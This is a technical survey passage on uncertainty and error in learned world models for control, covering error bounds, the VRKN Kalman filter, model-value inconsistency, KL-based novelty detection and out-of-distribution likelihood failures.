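Here $F$ is the transition model's prediction and $g$ is a target for the squared size of its response. The penalty is zero once the squared size reaches $g$. The penalty applies only to transitions in well-covered parts of the latent space, because forcing a strong response where data are scarce could make predictions worse.

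The researchers used each score to filter the commands of a random policy. The table gives the share of runs without a collision, over 200 runs of the simulated car and 50 runs of a real wheeled or walking robot on an equivalent task. The real robot had to avoid obstacles using two cameras mounted on its body.

| Score used by the filter | Car, ordinary model | Car, with shaping | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, with shaping |
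|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to recorded transitions | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

Shaping improved every score in both settings, but ensemble disagreement remained the weakest on the car. Its large gain on the robot isn't directly comparable with the gains in the other two rows, because in that test the ensemble filter looked many steps ahead and the others only one. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack with a fixed policy, failures fell from 24.3 per cent without a filter to 19.6 per cent with an ensemble filter on the ordinary model, and to 15.0 per cent with shaping.

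Shaping doesn't help with a wrong encoder, because it only changes how the prediction responds to the action after the encoder has produced a latent state. If a new image and a familiar one have the same latent state, the shaped model makes the same predictions for both. One could try the same penalty on the encoder's response to the image, which would resemble the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz constraint. But it would be much harder to decide which responses to strengthen, because an image has thousands of numbers and most of their possible changes don't matter, whereas a steering command is a single number that always affects the car.

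Yu and colleagues leave changes in the images to future work, but such changes may have affected their robot results. The ensemble filter rejected 54 per cent of the random policy's commands with the ordinary model and 59 per cent with shaping. The team suggests that changes in the scene increased disagreement, which then built up over the imagined rollouts. If so, the encoder was passing on visual changes that the predictors had not trained on, and the filter could not tell a harmless change of scene from a dangerous command.

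## How do errors in the encoder, dynamics and decoder combine?

An encoder error reaches the predicted image through the transition model and the decoder. Each can enlarge or shrink that error, and each adds its own. A bound on the image error after one step shows how much each part can contribute.

Write $\hat z_t$ for the latent state that the encoder produces, $z^\star_t$ for the correct one, and $z^\star_{t+1}$ for the correct one a step later. With $F$ for the transition model and $G$ for the decoder, the predicted image is $G(F(\hat z_t,a_t))$. Adding and subtracting two images that start from correct latent states splits its error into three differences:

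$$
\begin{aligned}
o_{t+1}-G(F(\hat z_t,a_t)) ={}& \underbrace{o_{t+1}-G(z^\star_{t+1})}_{\text{decoder}}
+\underbrace{G(z^\star_{t+1})-G(F(z^\star_t,a_t))}_{\text{dynamics}}\\
&+\underbrace{G(F(z^\star_t,a_t))-G(F(\hat z_t,a_t))}_{\text{encoder}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ be the distance between $\hat z_t$ and $z^\star_t$, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ the transition model's error when it starts from $z^\star_t$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dec}}$ the decoder's error when it receives $z^\star_{t+1}$. Suppose that $F$ multiplies the distance between two latent states by at most $L_F$, and that $G$ turns a latent distance $d$ into an image difference of at most $L_Gd$. The triangle inequality then gives

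$$
\|o_{t+1}-G(F(\hat z_t,a_t))\|\;\le\; L_GL_F\,\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+L_G\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}+\varepsilon_{\text{dec}} .
$$

The encoder misplaced the object by 0.3 because of its new colour. If both sensitivities are 1, adding a dynamics error of 0.01 and a decoder error of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.33. Latent disagreement addresses the dynamics error alone, so even a perfect ensemble would account for only about 3 per cent of the possible error.

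The ensemble also receives $\hat z_t$ instead of $z^\star_t$. To match what it measures, one can split the latent error differently, with $F^\star$ for the true latent dynamics:

$$
\|z^\star_{t+1}-F(\hat z_t,a_t)\|\;\le\;\|F^\star(z^\star_t,a_t)-F^\star(\hat z_t,a_t)\|+\|F^\star(\hat z_t,a_t)-F(\hat z_t,a_t)\| .
$$

The last term is the transition model's error at the state the encoder produced. It is small for the misplaced object because the model correctly predicts what would happen to an object at the wrong position. Low disagreement can therefore correctly indicate that this error is small without showing whether the prediction is right for the real state.

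The same derivation applies to the reward and failure heads if we replace the decoder with the head. A failure head can be very sensitive near the border between safe and unsafe states, so a small latent error may change its classification.

### Longer rollouts and unknown sensitivities

After $k$ imagined steps, the bound becomes

$$
L_G\big(L_F^{\,k}\,\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+(1+L_F+\dots+L_F^{\,k-1})\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\big)+\varepsilon_{\text{dec}} .
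$$

The table uses the same three errors, a decoder sensitivity of 1 and a rollout of 15 steps.

| $L_F$ | From the encoder | From the dynamics | From the decoder | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.59 |

With $L_F=0.9$, the initial encoder error fades and the dynamics error overtakes it. But a contracting model isn't always better, because $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is large if the model contracts where the real system doesn't, as in the fallen walker example.

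These totals are upper limits, and the real errors may partly cancel. In the one-step example, if the transition model and decoder preserve distances exactly, the image error lies between 0.27 and 0.33.

The sensitivities are hard to obtain for a trained network. Multiplying the sensitivities of the network's layers gives an upper limit for $L_F$, but ten layers at 1.5 each already give 58, and an encoder error of 0.3 could then contribute more than 17. *LEON* (2026), which derives a bound of this type for its own latent model, notes that the bound doesn't provide values for a trained model's constants and so doesn't certify the model's accuracy. The formula is more useful for showing where errors can enter than for computing their size.

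The derivation also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If the outcome is random, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ includes its unpredictable part, which disagreement is designed to exclude.

### Correct relative to what?

A latent state is correct only relative to something outside the encoder, such as a decoder, a task or a physical measurement. Suppose an encoder places every object 0.3 too far to the right, and the decoder draws every object 0.3 to the left of its encoded position. The offsets cancel, so the images are perfect. The encoded positions are correct for this decoder, even though they differ from the true positions by 0.3.

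Relative to a decoder, $z^\star$ is a latent state from which the decoder reconstructs the true image as accurately as it can. Several latent states may do this equally well. Even the best reconstruction may be poor, since a decoder trained only on wooden blocks may be unable to reconstruct a blue one. Relative to a task, $z^\star$ only has to lead to the right rewards or actions. An encoder that drops a block's colour can therefore be faultless for stacking blocks but useless for sorting them by colour.

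This choice determines whether encoder error appears in a bound. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) ties latent states to physical states through a map that preserves distances, so its bound includes encoder error, multiplied by the transition model's sensitivity over the whole plan. Encoder error enters a second time because the agent also receives its goal as an image, which the encoder has to process. With a sensitivity of 1, an encoder error of 0.3 and a transition error of 0.01, the predicted offset from the goal can be wrong by 0.61. The bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one is proportional to the largest such error among the candidate plans.

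*ATLAS* (2026) starts each rollout from the encoder's own output and compares it with the encoder's later outputs, so its bound excludes encoder error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* likewise defines the true latent dynamics relative to the chosen representation, and adds that they need not describe physical states. Both bounds are valid, but they limit how far the predicted latent state can be from the encoder's later output, which may not reflect what actually happens.

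A third approach avoids $z^\star$ and uses quantities that researchers can measure on recordings. *MotionCore* (2026), a model that generates video of moving rigid bodies, splits the image error into two parts. The first is reconstruction error, which remains after encoding and decoding the true image. The second is the latent prediction error multiplied by the decoder's sensitivity. But reconstruction error doesn't separate the encoder's errors from the decoder's. If a reconstructed block has the wrong colour, the encoder may have dropped the colour or the decoder may have failed to draw it.

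### Why joint training mixes the errors

In some latent models, researchers can work on one error at a time. *mLaSDI* (2025), a method for learning latent models of physics simulations, keeps the predicted latent trajectories unchanged after a first stage and then trains further decoders on the remaining error. According to *LAtent Phase Inference from Short time sequences using SHallow REcurrent Decoders (LAPIS-SHRED)* (2026), the errors from encoding, prediction over time, decoding and the gap between simulation and reality can be controlled independently.

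Dreamer trains its encoder, transition model and decoder together, so error can move from one to another. The KL term also penalises encoder output that is hard to predict, so the dynamics error may fall only because the encoder has dropped a detail, which moves the error from the dynamics term to the encoder term.

Encoder error can also look like a property of the dynamics. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) deliberately models it as extra drift and noise in the equations for the latent state. Becker and Neumann found that something similar happens unintentionally in every RSSM.

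When an RSSM processes a recording, it infers each latent state from the previous latent state, the last action and the current image. Later images can't change the result. The correct calculation, called smoothing, also uses the rest of the recording, because a later image often settles what an earlier one left unclear:

$$
\text{RSSM: } q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)
\qquad
\text{smoothing: } q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{\ge t-1},o_{\ge t}) .
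$$

Becker and Neumann illustrate the difference with a box. Someone tells you it contains a hamster, and you believe them, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied. If you can't revise your earlier belief, you have to conclude that a hamster turned into a cat, and you will expect other hamsters to do the same.

The effect on a transition model is similar. Suppose a blurred first image leaves a motionless block's position uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a sharp second image shows its exact position. With smoothing, the model corrects the first position and learns that the block stayed still. An RSSM keeps its first estimate, so it has to treat the difference as movement. If it starts from its best guess in each recording, it learns a movement variance of 0.09, when the true variance is zero.

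Formally, the training objective falls short of the log-probability of the recordings by the KL divergence between the inferred distribution over latent states and the exact distribution given all the images. Smoothing eliminates this gap for a linear system with Gaussian noise, but the RSSM's inference generally can't, even for such a system.

### The linear-Gaussian experiment

To measure the effect, Becker and Neumann built an artificial system with four state variables that oscillate with slight damping. The true transition noise had a variance of 0.01. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and learned only the transition matrix and the noise variance, with everything else in the generative model set to its correct value.

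With the smoothing objective, the learned variance matched the true variance. With the RSSM objective, the learned variance was much too large, and the learned matrix was about ten times as far from the true matrix. Smoothing gave the same results with an exact formula as with a neural network, so the difference came from the objective and not from the use of a network.

Inflated noise could also weaken some measures of disagreement. The Jensen–Rényi divergence, for example, gives less weight to a gap between two members' means when they predict more noise. If inference error causes the extra noise, uncertainty about an earlier image makes the ensemble appear to agree more. Becker and Neumann did not measure disagreement, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect is.

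RSSMs nevertheless work well for control, and Becker and Neumann argue that this is partly because the inflated noise keeps the model from making overconfident predictions, as explicit epistemic uncertainty does in other model-based agents. To test this, they gave an RSSM a second recurrent network that read each recording backwards, so that the model could use later images. Performance fell. With the PlaNet agent, the average score dropped from 783 to 233 for catching a ball in a cup and from 627 to 520 for cheetah running.

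They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that repeated predictions differ, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. On average, it did not help either version. These results fit their explanation but, as they also suggest, the backward network may have been poorly designed.

### A Kalman filter in latent space

Becker and Neumann's alternative is the variational recurrent Kalman network, or VRKN. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a Gaussian prediction with a Gaussian measurement according to how precise each one is. One step works as follows:

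1. The encoder turns the image into a latent measurement, with a variance for every coordinate.
2. The filter combines this measurement with the predicted latent state. An image that shows little can receive a large variance and then hardly changes the result.
3. The transition model predicts the next latent state with a linear formula, whose coefficients a network computes from the current estimate and the action.

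Because the formula is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the model can calculate exactly how later images change its estimates of earlier latent states, with no extra parameters. It has no deterministic memory, and it uses dropout in the transition model to represent epistemic uncertainty.

On ordinary control tasks, the VRKN did about as well as the RSSM. Performance on some tasks depended heavily on dropout. Without it, the Dreamer version's score on the pole swing-up task fell from 819 to 442.

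The researchers then changed four tasks so that uncertainty would matter more. They added noise to the actions and hid parts of the image behind drifting discs or sliding walls. In other tests, the agent received only one image in every four to eight, with or without action noise. The table shows the mean final score, averaged across the four tasks, out of a possible 1,000.

| Condition | VRKN | RSSM |
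|---|---:|---:|
| Drifting discs, noisy actions | 557 | 510 |
| Sliding walls, noisy actions | 752 | 685 |
| Missing images | 543 | 397 |
| Missing images, noisy actions | 497 | 295 |

The VRKN's advantage over the RSSM was largest when images were missing. During a gap, the latent state drifts from the true state, and the next image reveals the accumulated error. Smoothing can spread the correction over all the steps in the gap, whereas an RSSM applies it all at the last step. In the cup task with missing images and noisy actions, the VRKN scored 633 and the RSSM 203. The RSSM did slightly better in the walking task with discs drifting in front of the walker (565 against 540).

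The tests with hidden image regions were easier than real occlusion in one respect, because training ignored the hidden pixels. This required knowing which pixels were hidden, which Becker and Neumann acknowledge is unrealistic. The results are all rewards, so they don't show whether the predicted variances matched real errors or whether dropout could be used to detect unfamiliar situations. The VRKN also differs from the RSSM in its memory, transition model and objective, so better uncertainty estimates may not explain the whole gain. Becker and Neumann later worked with Niklas Freymuth on *KalMamba* (2024), which is intended to make probabilistic state-space models more efficient.

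### Plausible images from wrong latent states

A decoder receives only the latent state, so a given state produces the same image whether or not it is correct. In the colour example, the decoder draws the misplaced object sharply, at the wrong position and in the old colour. Better training on the same recordings would make this wrong image more convincing.

In an imagined rollout, the decoder can produce a plausible image from a wrong latent state. If the transition model moves a fallen walker's latent state towards those of upright walkers, the decoder draws an upright walker. The image can even become sharper as the rollout gets further from the truth, because the latent state is getting closer to those the decoder was trained on.

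Blur instead occurs because a decoder trained with squared error outputs the average of all the training images that shared a latent state. If a block was on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, the decoder outputs two faint blocks. Blur therefore reflects details that the latent state didn't determine during training. It doesn't indicate whether the encoder produced the right latent state for the current image.

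In the cup task with partly hidden images, Becker and Neumann report that the RSSM's reconstructions did not show the ball's position, although the ball was partly visible in most images. The VRKN's reconstructions showed it and were much better overall, but the agent's reward rose only slightly.

### Why the decoder's likelihood is not calibrated

The decoder also assigns a probability to every possible image, and one might hope to use this as an uncertainty estimate. Becker and Neumann follow Hafner and colleagues in using a Gaussian whose mean comes from a network and whose variance is fixed. For an image of $N$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

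$$
-\ln p(o\mid z)=\frac{\|o-G(z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac N2\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) .
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same for every pixel and every latent state, so the predicted width is no larger in an unfamiliar scene than in a familiar one. In practice $\sigma$ sets the weight of the squared error relative to the KL term during training. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that weight by 100.

If $\sigma$ were calibrated and the errors were Gaussian, about 68 per cent of pixel errors would be smaller than $\sigma$. But if $\sigma = 1$ and pixel values and predictions are between 0 and 1, no error can be larger than $\sigma$, however bad the prediction.

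The formula also treats pixels as independent. Suppose the decoder draws a block of 20 by 20 pixels in the wrong place in a 64 by 64 colour image, and the block differs from the background by 0.5 in each colour channel. Then 2,400 of the image's 12,288 numbers are wrong and the squared error is 600, whether the block is 25 or 40 pixels from its true position. A harmless change in the light that brightens the whole scene by 0.25 would give a larger squared error of 768.

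A network could also predict the variance, as Becker and Neumann note. It would learn which parts of the recorded images are hard to reconstruct, such as the edges of moving objects. But for a familiar latent state, it would predict the variance it learned for that state, even if the encoder produced the state by mistake. Checking predicted uncertainty against measured error doesn't remove this difficulty. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists several such checks and notes that none of them automatically validates a model's internal representation.

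### Comparing separately trained models

Comparing two world models with separate encoders could reveal an encoder error, but their latent states can't be compared directly because each encoder has its own code. Suppose one model encodes a block's position $x$ as $x$, the other encodes it as $1-x$, and each has a decoder that matches its encoder. If the block is at 0.2, the latent states are 0.2 and 0.8, although both models place the block at 0.2. If both latent states are 0.3, one model places the block at 0.3 and the other at 0.7.

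One could fit a translation between the two latent spaces using recordings that both models have processed. This would work well for $x$ and $1-x$. In a real model, the recordings would cover only familiar situations, so the translation might fail in the unfamiliar ones where the comparison matters most.

A safer approach is to compare outputs that mean the same thing in both models, though each output misses some errors.

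| Output | What a difference shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted image | The models predict different scenes | Light and background can outweigh a small object |
| Predicted reward | The models predict different immediate results | Ignores hazards that don't affect the reward |
| Predicted value | The models predict different long-term rewards | Errors at different steps can cancel |
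| Chosen action | The agents would behave differently | Two different actions may both be good |

LOVE, for example, compares returns, but values and actions depend on more than the world model. Two agents might represent a scene equally well and still pass an obstacle on different sides. If their models predict the same image and reward, the difference in actions is more likely to come from the policies than from the encoders.

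### Inconsistent value predictions

Comparing values doesn't always require several models. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtain several estimates from one world model and one value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from a given state. An agent can apply the value function immediately, or it can imagine $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards and apply the value function to the state it reaches:

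$$
\hat v^{\,k}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{\,i-1}\hat r_i+\gamma^{\,k}\,\hat v(\hat s_k) .
$$

If the model and the value function were both exact, the expected estimate would be the same for every $k$. Filos and colleagues therefore use the standard deviation of the estimates across different $k$ as an uncertainty signal, which they call model-value inconsistency.

For example, suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. In a familiar state with a value of 10, the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state that is also worth 10. The one-step estimate is $1+0.9\times10=10$, which matches the value function. In an unfamiliar state, the value function might again give 10 while the model predicts no reward and next states worth 5 and then 4. The zero-, one- and two-step estimates are then 10, 4.5 and 3.24, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. At least one of the model and the value function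 must be wrong, but the standard deviation doesn't show which.

Filos and colleagues first tested this on a 5-by-5 grid, leaving one corner out of the training data. Inconsistency was higher in that corner than in the visited cells. With rollouts of up to 20 steps, its pattern across the grid resembled that of the disagreement among several separately trained value functions.

A larger test used five video games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The agent, Muesli, learns to predict rewards and values from images. After 100 million frames, inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on levels the agent had never seen. Agents trained on more levels had lower inconsistency and higher scores on the unseen levels.

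This is evidence that the signal responds to unfamiliar images, at least on average. The researchers did not isolate the encoder, since a new level differs in both appearance and layout. They also did not check whether the individual states with the highest inconsistency had the largest value errors. They had added fixed random networks to Muesli's reward and value heads to make predictions in unvisited states more varied, so the result may not hold for an unmodified agent.

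They also tested changed dynamics in the small grid by raising the randomness of movement from 0.1 to 0.5. A policy that chose the actions with the lowest inconsistency still avoided the unvisited corner well. The test measured where the policy went, so it doesn't show whether inconsistency rises when the dynamics change.

The exploration experiment combined inconsistency with Dreamer on the walking task and made rewards rarer by setting every reward below a threshold to zero. The agents planned each action, and most of them received a bonus for uncertainty. The table gives average scores over three runs, rounded to the nearest ten.

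| Agent | No threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dreamer, no planning | 1,000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the average estimate, no bonus | 1,000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Bonus for inconsistency | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Bonus for disagreement of several value functions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Bonus for disagreement of several models | 1,000 | 910 | 730 | 210 |

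Inconsistency did at least as well as the explicit ensembles while using a single model. Part of the gain over Dreamer came from averaging the estimates, since planning with the average alone also improved the score.

The signal is hard to use as a warning in Dreamer, however. Filos and colleagues point out that Dreamer trains its value function only on imagined rollouts, which makes the value function consistent with the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a fallen walker will soon be running, the value function learns to give the fallen walker a high value. All the estimates may then be similar but too high. Muesli's value function learns from rewards in the real environment, so its estimates can still differ from the model's.

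All the estimates also start from the same encoded state, so inconsistency, like disagreement, can't reveal that the encoder has mapped a new image to the same state as a familiar one.

Berger and colleagues list inconsistency among the methods that rely on latent uncertainty to reflect long-term reliability. They tested ensemble disagreement, not inconsistency, so their results don't show whether inconsistency would reveal a rollout that drifts towards familiar states. It might reveal this better than disagreement, because the drift affects the value estimate after five imagined steps but not the immediate one. But this would only work if the value function hadn't learned from the same drifting rollouts.

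*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used estimates of this type to limit the effect of bad rollouts. Dreamer trains its policy on a weighted average of value estimates from different rollout lengths. The paper's version moves weight from longer rollouts to shorter ones when an imagined step has little support in the training data. This reduces the influence of transition errors late in the rollout, but an encoder error at the start affects the short estimates as well as the long ones.

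## Can the next camera image reveal what disagreement misses?

A robot can compute latent disagreement before it acts, but the result depends only on what the model has already encoded and predicted. After the action, the robot can compare the prediction with a new camera image, which the transition model did not produce. In the tomato experiment, the predictors agreed while the prediction error stayed high, so a signal based on that error could have given a warning.

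That warning would have come after the arm had started to move. A check on the next image can stop a robot from continuing with a bad plan, but it can't prevent the first bad action, such as one that topples a Jenga tower.

### What each signal compares

Three signals use the parts of an RSSM directly. With $G$ for the decoder and the errors averaged over pixels, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{KL divergence:} \quad & \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big) \\
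\text{reconstruction error:} \quad & |o_t-G(h_t,z_t)| \\
\text{one-step prediction error:} \quad & |o_t-G(h_t,\hat z_t)| .
\end{aligned}
$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new image moves the model's distribution over latent states. It rises when the outcome differs from the forecast, if the encoder registers the difference. Training already penalises it, so computing it takes almost no extra work.

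Reconstruction error measures the difference between the camera image and the decoder's reconstruction of it, which is made after the encoder has processed the image. It can reveal a colour or a maze wall that the encoder dropped, because it compares pixels rather than latent states. It mostly misses errors in the transition model, because the encoder has already used the image to correct the random part of the state.

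One-step prediction error compares the camera image with the one decoded from the state the model predicted before that image arrived. A high value can come from errors in the transition model, the encoder or the decoder, or from ordinary randomness. Models without a decoder can instead use the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the new image.

Other signals ignore the forecast and measure how unusual the new observation is. One can compute its distance to the nearest training examples, or its Mahalanobis distance from their average $\mu$,

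$$
d(x)^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),
$$

where the covariance $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. A density model instead learns how probable each region is, and the flow-matching filter of Yu and colleagues used a learned distribution of transitions in this way. In the world model's own latent space, all these scores miss whatever the encoder has merged with something familiar. In the features of a separately pretrained network, a new colour is more likely to register. But a score based on a single image misses changed physics if each image still looks ordinary.

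Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the distance with a prediction task. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a vector, and a second network trains to reproduce that vector on the training data. The second network's error is the signal. Since the target is always the same for a given input, a familiar random event doesn't raise the error once training has covered its outcomes. RND fails if the second network learns a rule that also matches the random network far outside the training data. For example, if the random network computed $2x$ and the second network learned exactly that from values between 0 and 1, its error would still be zero at $x=5$. Wen and colleagues also point out that a version that receives only the latent state has no information about the action.

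### A surprising image may be familiar

A familiar random event can produce a large KL divergence. Suppose that one categorical variable records whether the block slides or sticks, each of which happens in half of the recordings. A perfect prior gives each outcome a probability of one half. When the image shows which one happened, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. For an outcome that happens once in 100 pulls, and to which the prior correctly gives a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6 nats. More training can't reduce either value, because the prior is already correct. Latent disagreement would be near zero in both cases.

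One remedy is to discount the part of an error that ordinary variation could explain. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a drone that must reach the place shown in a photograph. Its model predicts the features of a future image and the directions in which they could plausibly vary, for instance because a building hides part of the scene. It then splits the gap between the predicted features and those of the goal photograph into a part along these directions and a remainder. If the gap is $(3,4)$ and only the first coordinate could plausibly vary, the remainder is 4.

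Zhu and colleagues use the remainder to choose between flight paths, not to raise alarms. If they used it as an alarm, the hidden building would not trigger it, but neither would a real fault whose effect happened to lie along a permitted direction.

### A low divergence when the encoder discounts the image

The opposite failure occurs when the encoder gives the image too little weight. In the earlier example, the estimate from memory was that a block was at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The image alone suggested 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the combined estimate was 0.54. The KL divergence between this posterior and the prior is only 0.08 nats. It would have been 8.0 nats if the posterior mean had been 0.9 with the same precision. Even if somebody really moved the block, the divergence stays low because the encoder treats the image as noise.

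In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the posterior equals the prior whatever the image contains. The divergence is then always zero, so even an unexpected image produces no surprise. Feature collapse can have the same result for a particular image if the encoder maps a strange scene to the latent state that the model predicted for an ordinary one.

### A limit that moves with the image

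Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, try to handle both failures without choosing a fixed threshold. They compare the KL divergence with a limit that the model recomputes for each image. With $h_0$ for an empty memory, their detector raises an alarm unless

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)\;\le\;&\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big)\\
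&-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,q(z_t\mid h_0,o_t)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand side measures how much the image helps to recover the full posterior without memory. On familiar data, the image should help a good deal, and the memory should already have predicted most of the image's content. If the image makes the memory-free estimate worse, the right-hand side is negative, and the detector raises an alarm immediately because the left-hand side can't be below zero.

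The moved block shows why this can work better than a fixed threshold. Suppose that without memory, the model would estimate the block's position as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that it combines evidence by Bayes' rule.

| Position suggested by the image | KL divergence | Limit | Alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.297 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.021 | Yes |

The divergence is small in both rows, but the limit falls below it when the image and memory conflict. For the block that slides half the time, the divergence and the limit are both 0.69 if the memory-free forecast also gives even odds, so there is no alarm. A rare event can still cause an alarm, even when the memory predicts its probability correctly. If the memory gives the event a probability of 1 per cent and the memory-free forecast gives it 50 per cent, the divergence is 4.6 when the event happens and the limit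 is 0.69.

The bound also can't flag any image after complete posterior collapse, because both sides are then zero and the inequality always holds. The model encounters an empty memory only at the start of an episode, so its memory-free estimates for later images may be unreliable. The theoretical argument for the bound assumes that training has brought the divergence to zero and that the model's distributions are correct. It gives a reason to use the bound but doesn't establish a false-alarm rate.

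### Delays and false alarms

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents on small grid worlds, Atari games and DeepMind control tasks seen through a camera. They then changed each environment permanently and recorded 300 episodes per change, without retraining the agent. The delay is the number of steps from when a change first becomes visible until the alarm.

They compared the bound with two other detectors. PP-Mare measures the average pixel difference between the image decoded from the prior and the one decoded from the posterior. RIQN uses five models that predict the features of the next observation and accumulates their errors over time. The researchers tuned both detectors for each group of tests, but the bound needed no tuning. Each cell below gives the delay in steps, then the AUROC.

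| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway, invisible cars | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.3; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Boxing, one arm | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Seaquest, gravity | 45.8; 0.95 | 24.1; 0.88 | 157.3; 0.39 |
| Humanoid, strong noise | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 258.5; 0.37 | 1.5; 0.98 |
| Walker, weak noise | 17.6; 0.57 | 50.9; 0.41 | 2.7; 0.88 |
| Walker, high friction | 5.9; ≥0.99 | 2.0; 0.96 | 13.6; 0.72 |
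| Four-legged robot, high damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

The bound detected the invisible cars and the strong noise almost at once. It also detected higher friction within six steps, so it isn't limited to changes in appearance. But none of the three detectors separated the damped robot from the ordinary one better than chance. The AUROC in the first column is for the KL divergence alone, because the researchers did not compute one for the full inequality.

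The bound's main advantage was its false-alarm rate, which was at most 1 per cent in every unchanged environment. PP-Mare's rate reached 4 per cent at worst. RIQN averaged 31 per cent on Atari and 28 per cent on the control tasks, so some of its delays were short because it often raised alarms even when nothing had changed. Even a 1 per cent rate can be high for a robot. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 63 per cent of fault-free 100-step runs would contain at least one.

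Some alarms resulted from the agent's habits during training. In one grid world, the agent always approached a door from the left, so the model never learned what the other side looked like. When the researchers disabled the goal and the agent wandered further, the detector flagged the back of the door as new. Its accuracy at finding the intended change was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 after training included approaches from both sides. The first alarms correctly indicated that the model lacked data, but they would have misled an operator looking for a change in the world.

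The agent's policy was not a comparable warning sign. The randomness of its choices was only weakly related to the KL divergence, whether or not the detector detected something new.

### Errors over sixteen steps

A single step may be too short for a small change in physics to show. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) use DreamerV3 to predict 16 steps ahead and, once those steps have passed, average the error over all of them. They propose an emergency stop when the average crosses a threshold.

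Most of their tests used measurements of position and velocity instead of images. When they raised gravity by 50 per cent, a simulated walker dropped to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. When they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, the average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, with the clearest mismatch in the elbow's rotation. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick and saw a clear peak in the error, although the ordinary fluctuations were larger than in simulation.

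Averaging error across measurements can hide a fault. Some changes were indistinguishable from noise in the overall error, even though individual measurements had shifted noticeably. With physical measurements, a researcher can check the elbow separately. This is harder with latent coordinates, which aren't labeled by joint, and with pixels, where it is hard to tell which joint caused an error.

The only test with images was a demonstration in a moon-landing game, with no detection rate reported. After an unexpected push, the predicted craft kept descending while the real one flew to the right. The predictions later moved closer to the images, until the craft had drifted so far that it vanished from the predictions. The unmodelled force had led to a scene outside the training data. Domberg and Schildbach stress that the method detects abnormal situations but can't interpret them.

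### Why a novel image can score as more familiar

Domberg and Schildbach also expect reconstruction to get worse as images move away from the training data, but research on generative models found an exception. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on the animal and vehicle photographs of CIFAR-10, then measured how probable the house numbers of SVHN were under the model.

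The measure was bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, with the higher likelihood going to a type of image the model had never seen. Two other kinds of model had the same problem, including variational autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder resemble those of an RSSM. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

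A model can assign an image a high density and still almost never generate images like it. For example, the joint density of 3,072 independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 is highest when all of them are exactly 0, but a random sample will practically never be close to that point. Almost all samples have a squared length near 3,072, where the density is lower by a factor of about $e^{1536}$. If the variables were pixel deviations from grey, a plain grey image would have the highest density but look nothing like a typical sample.

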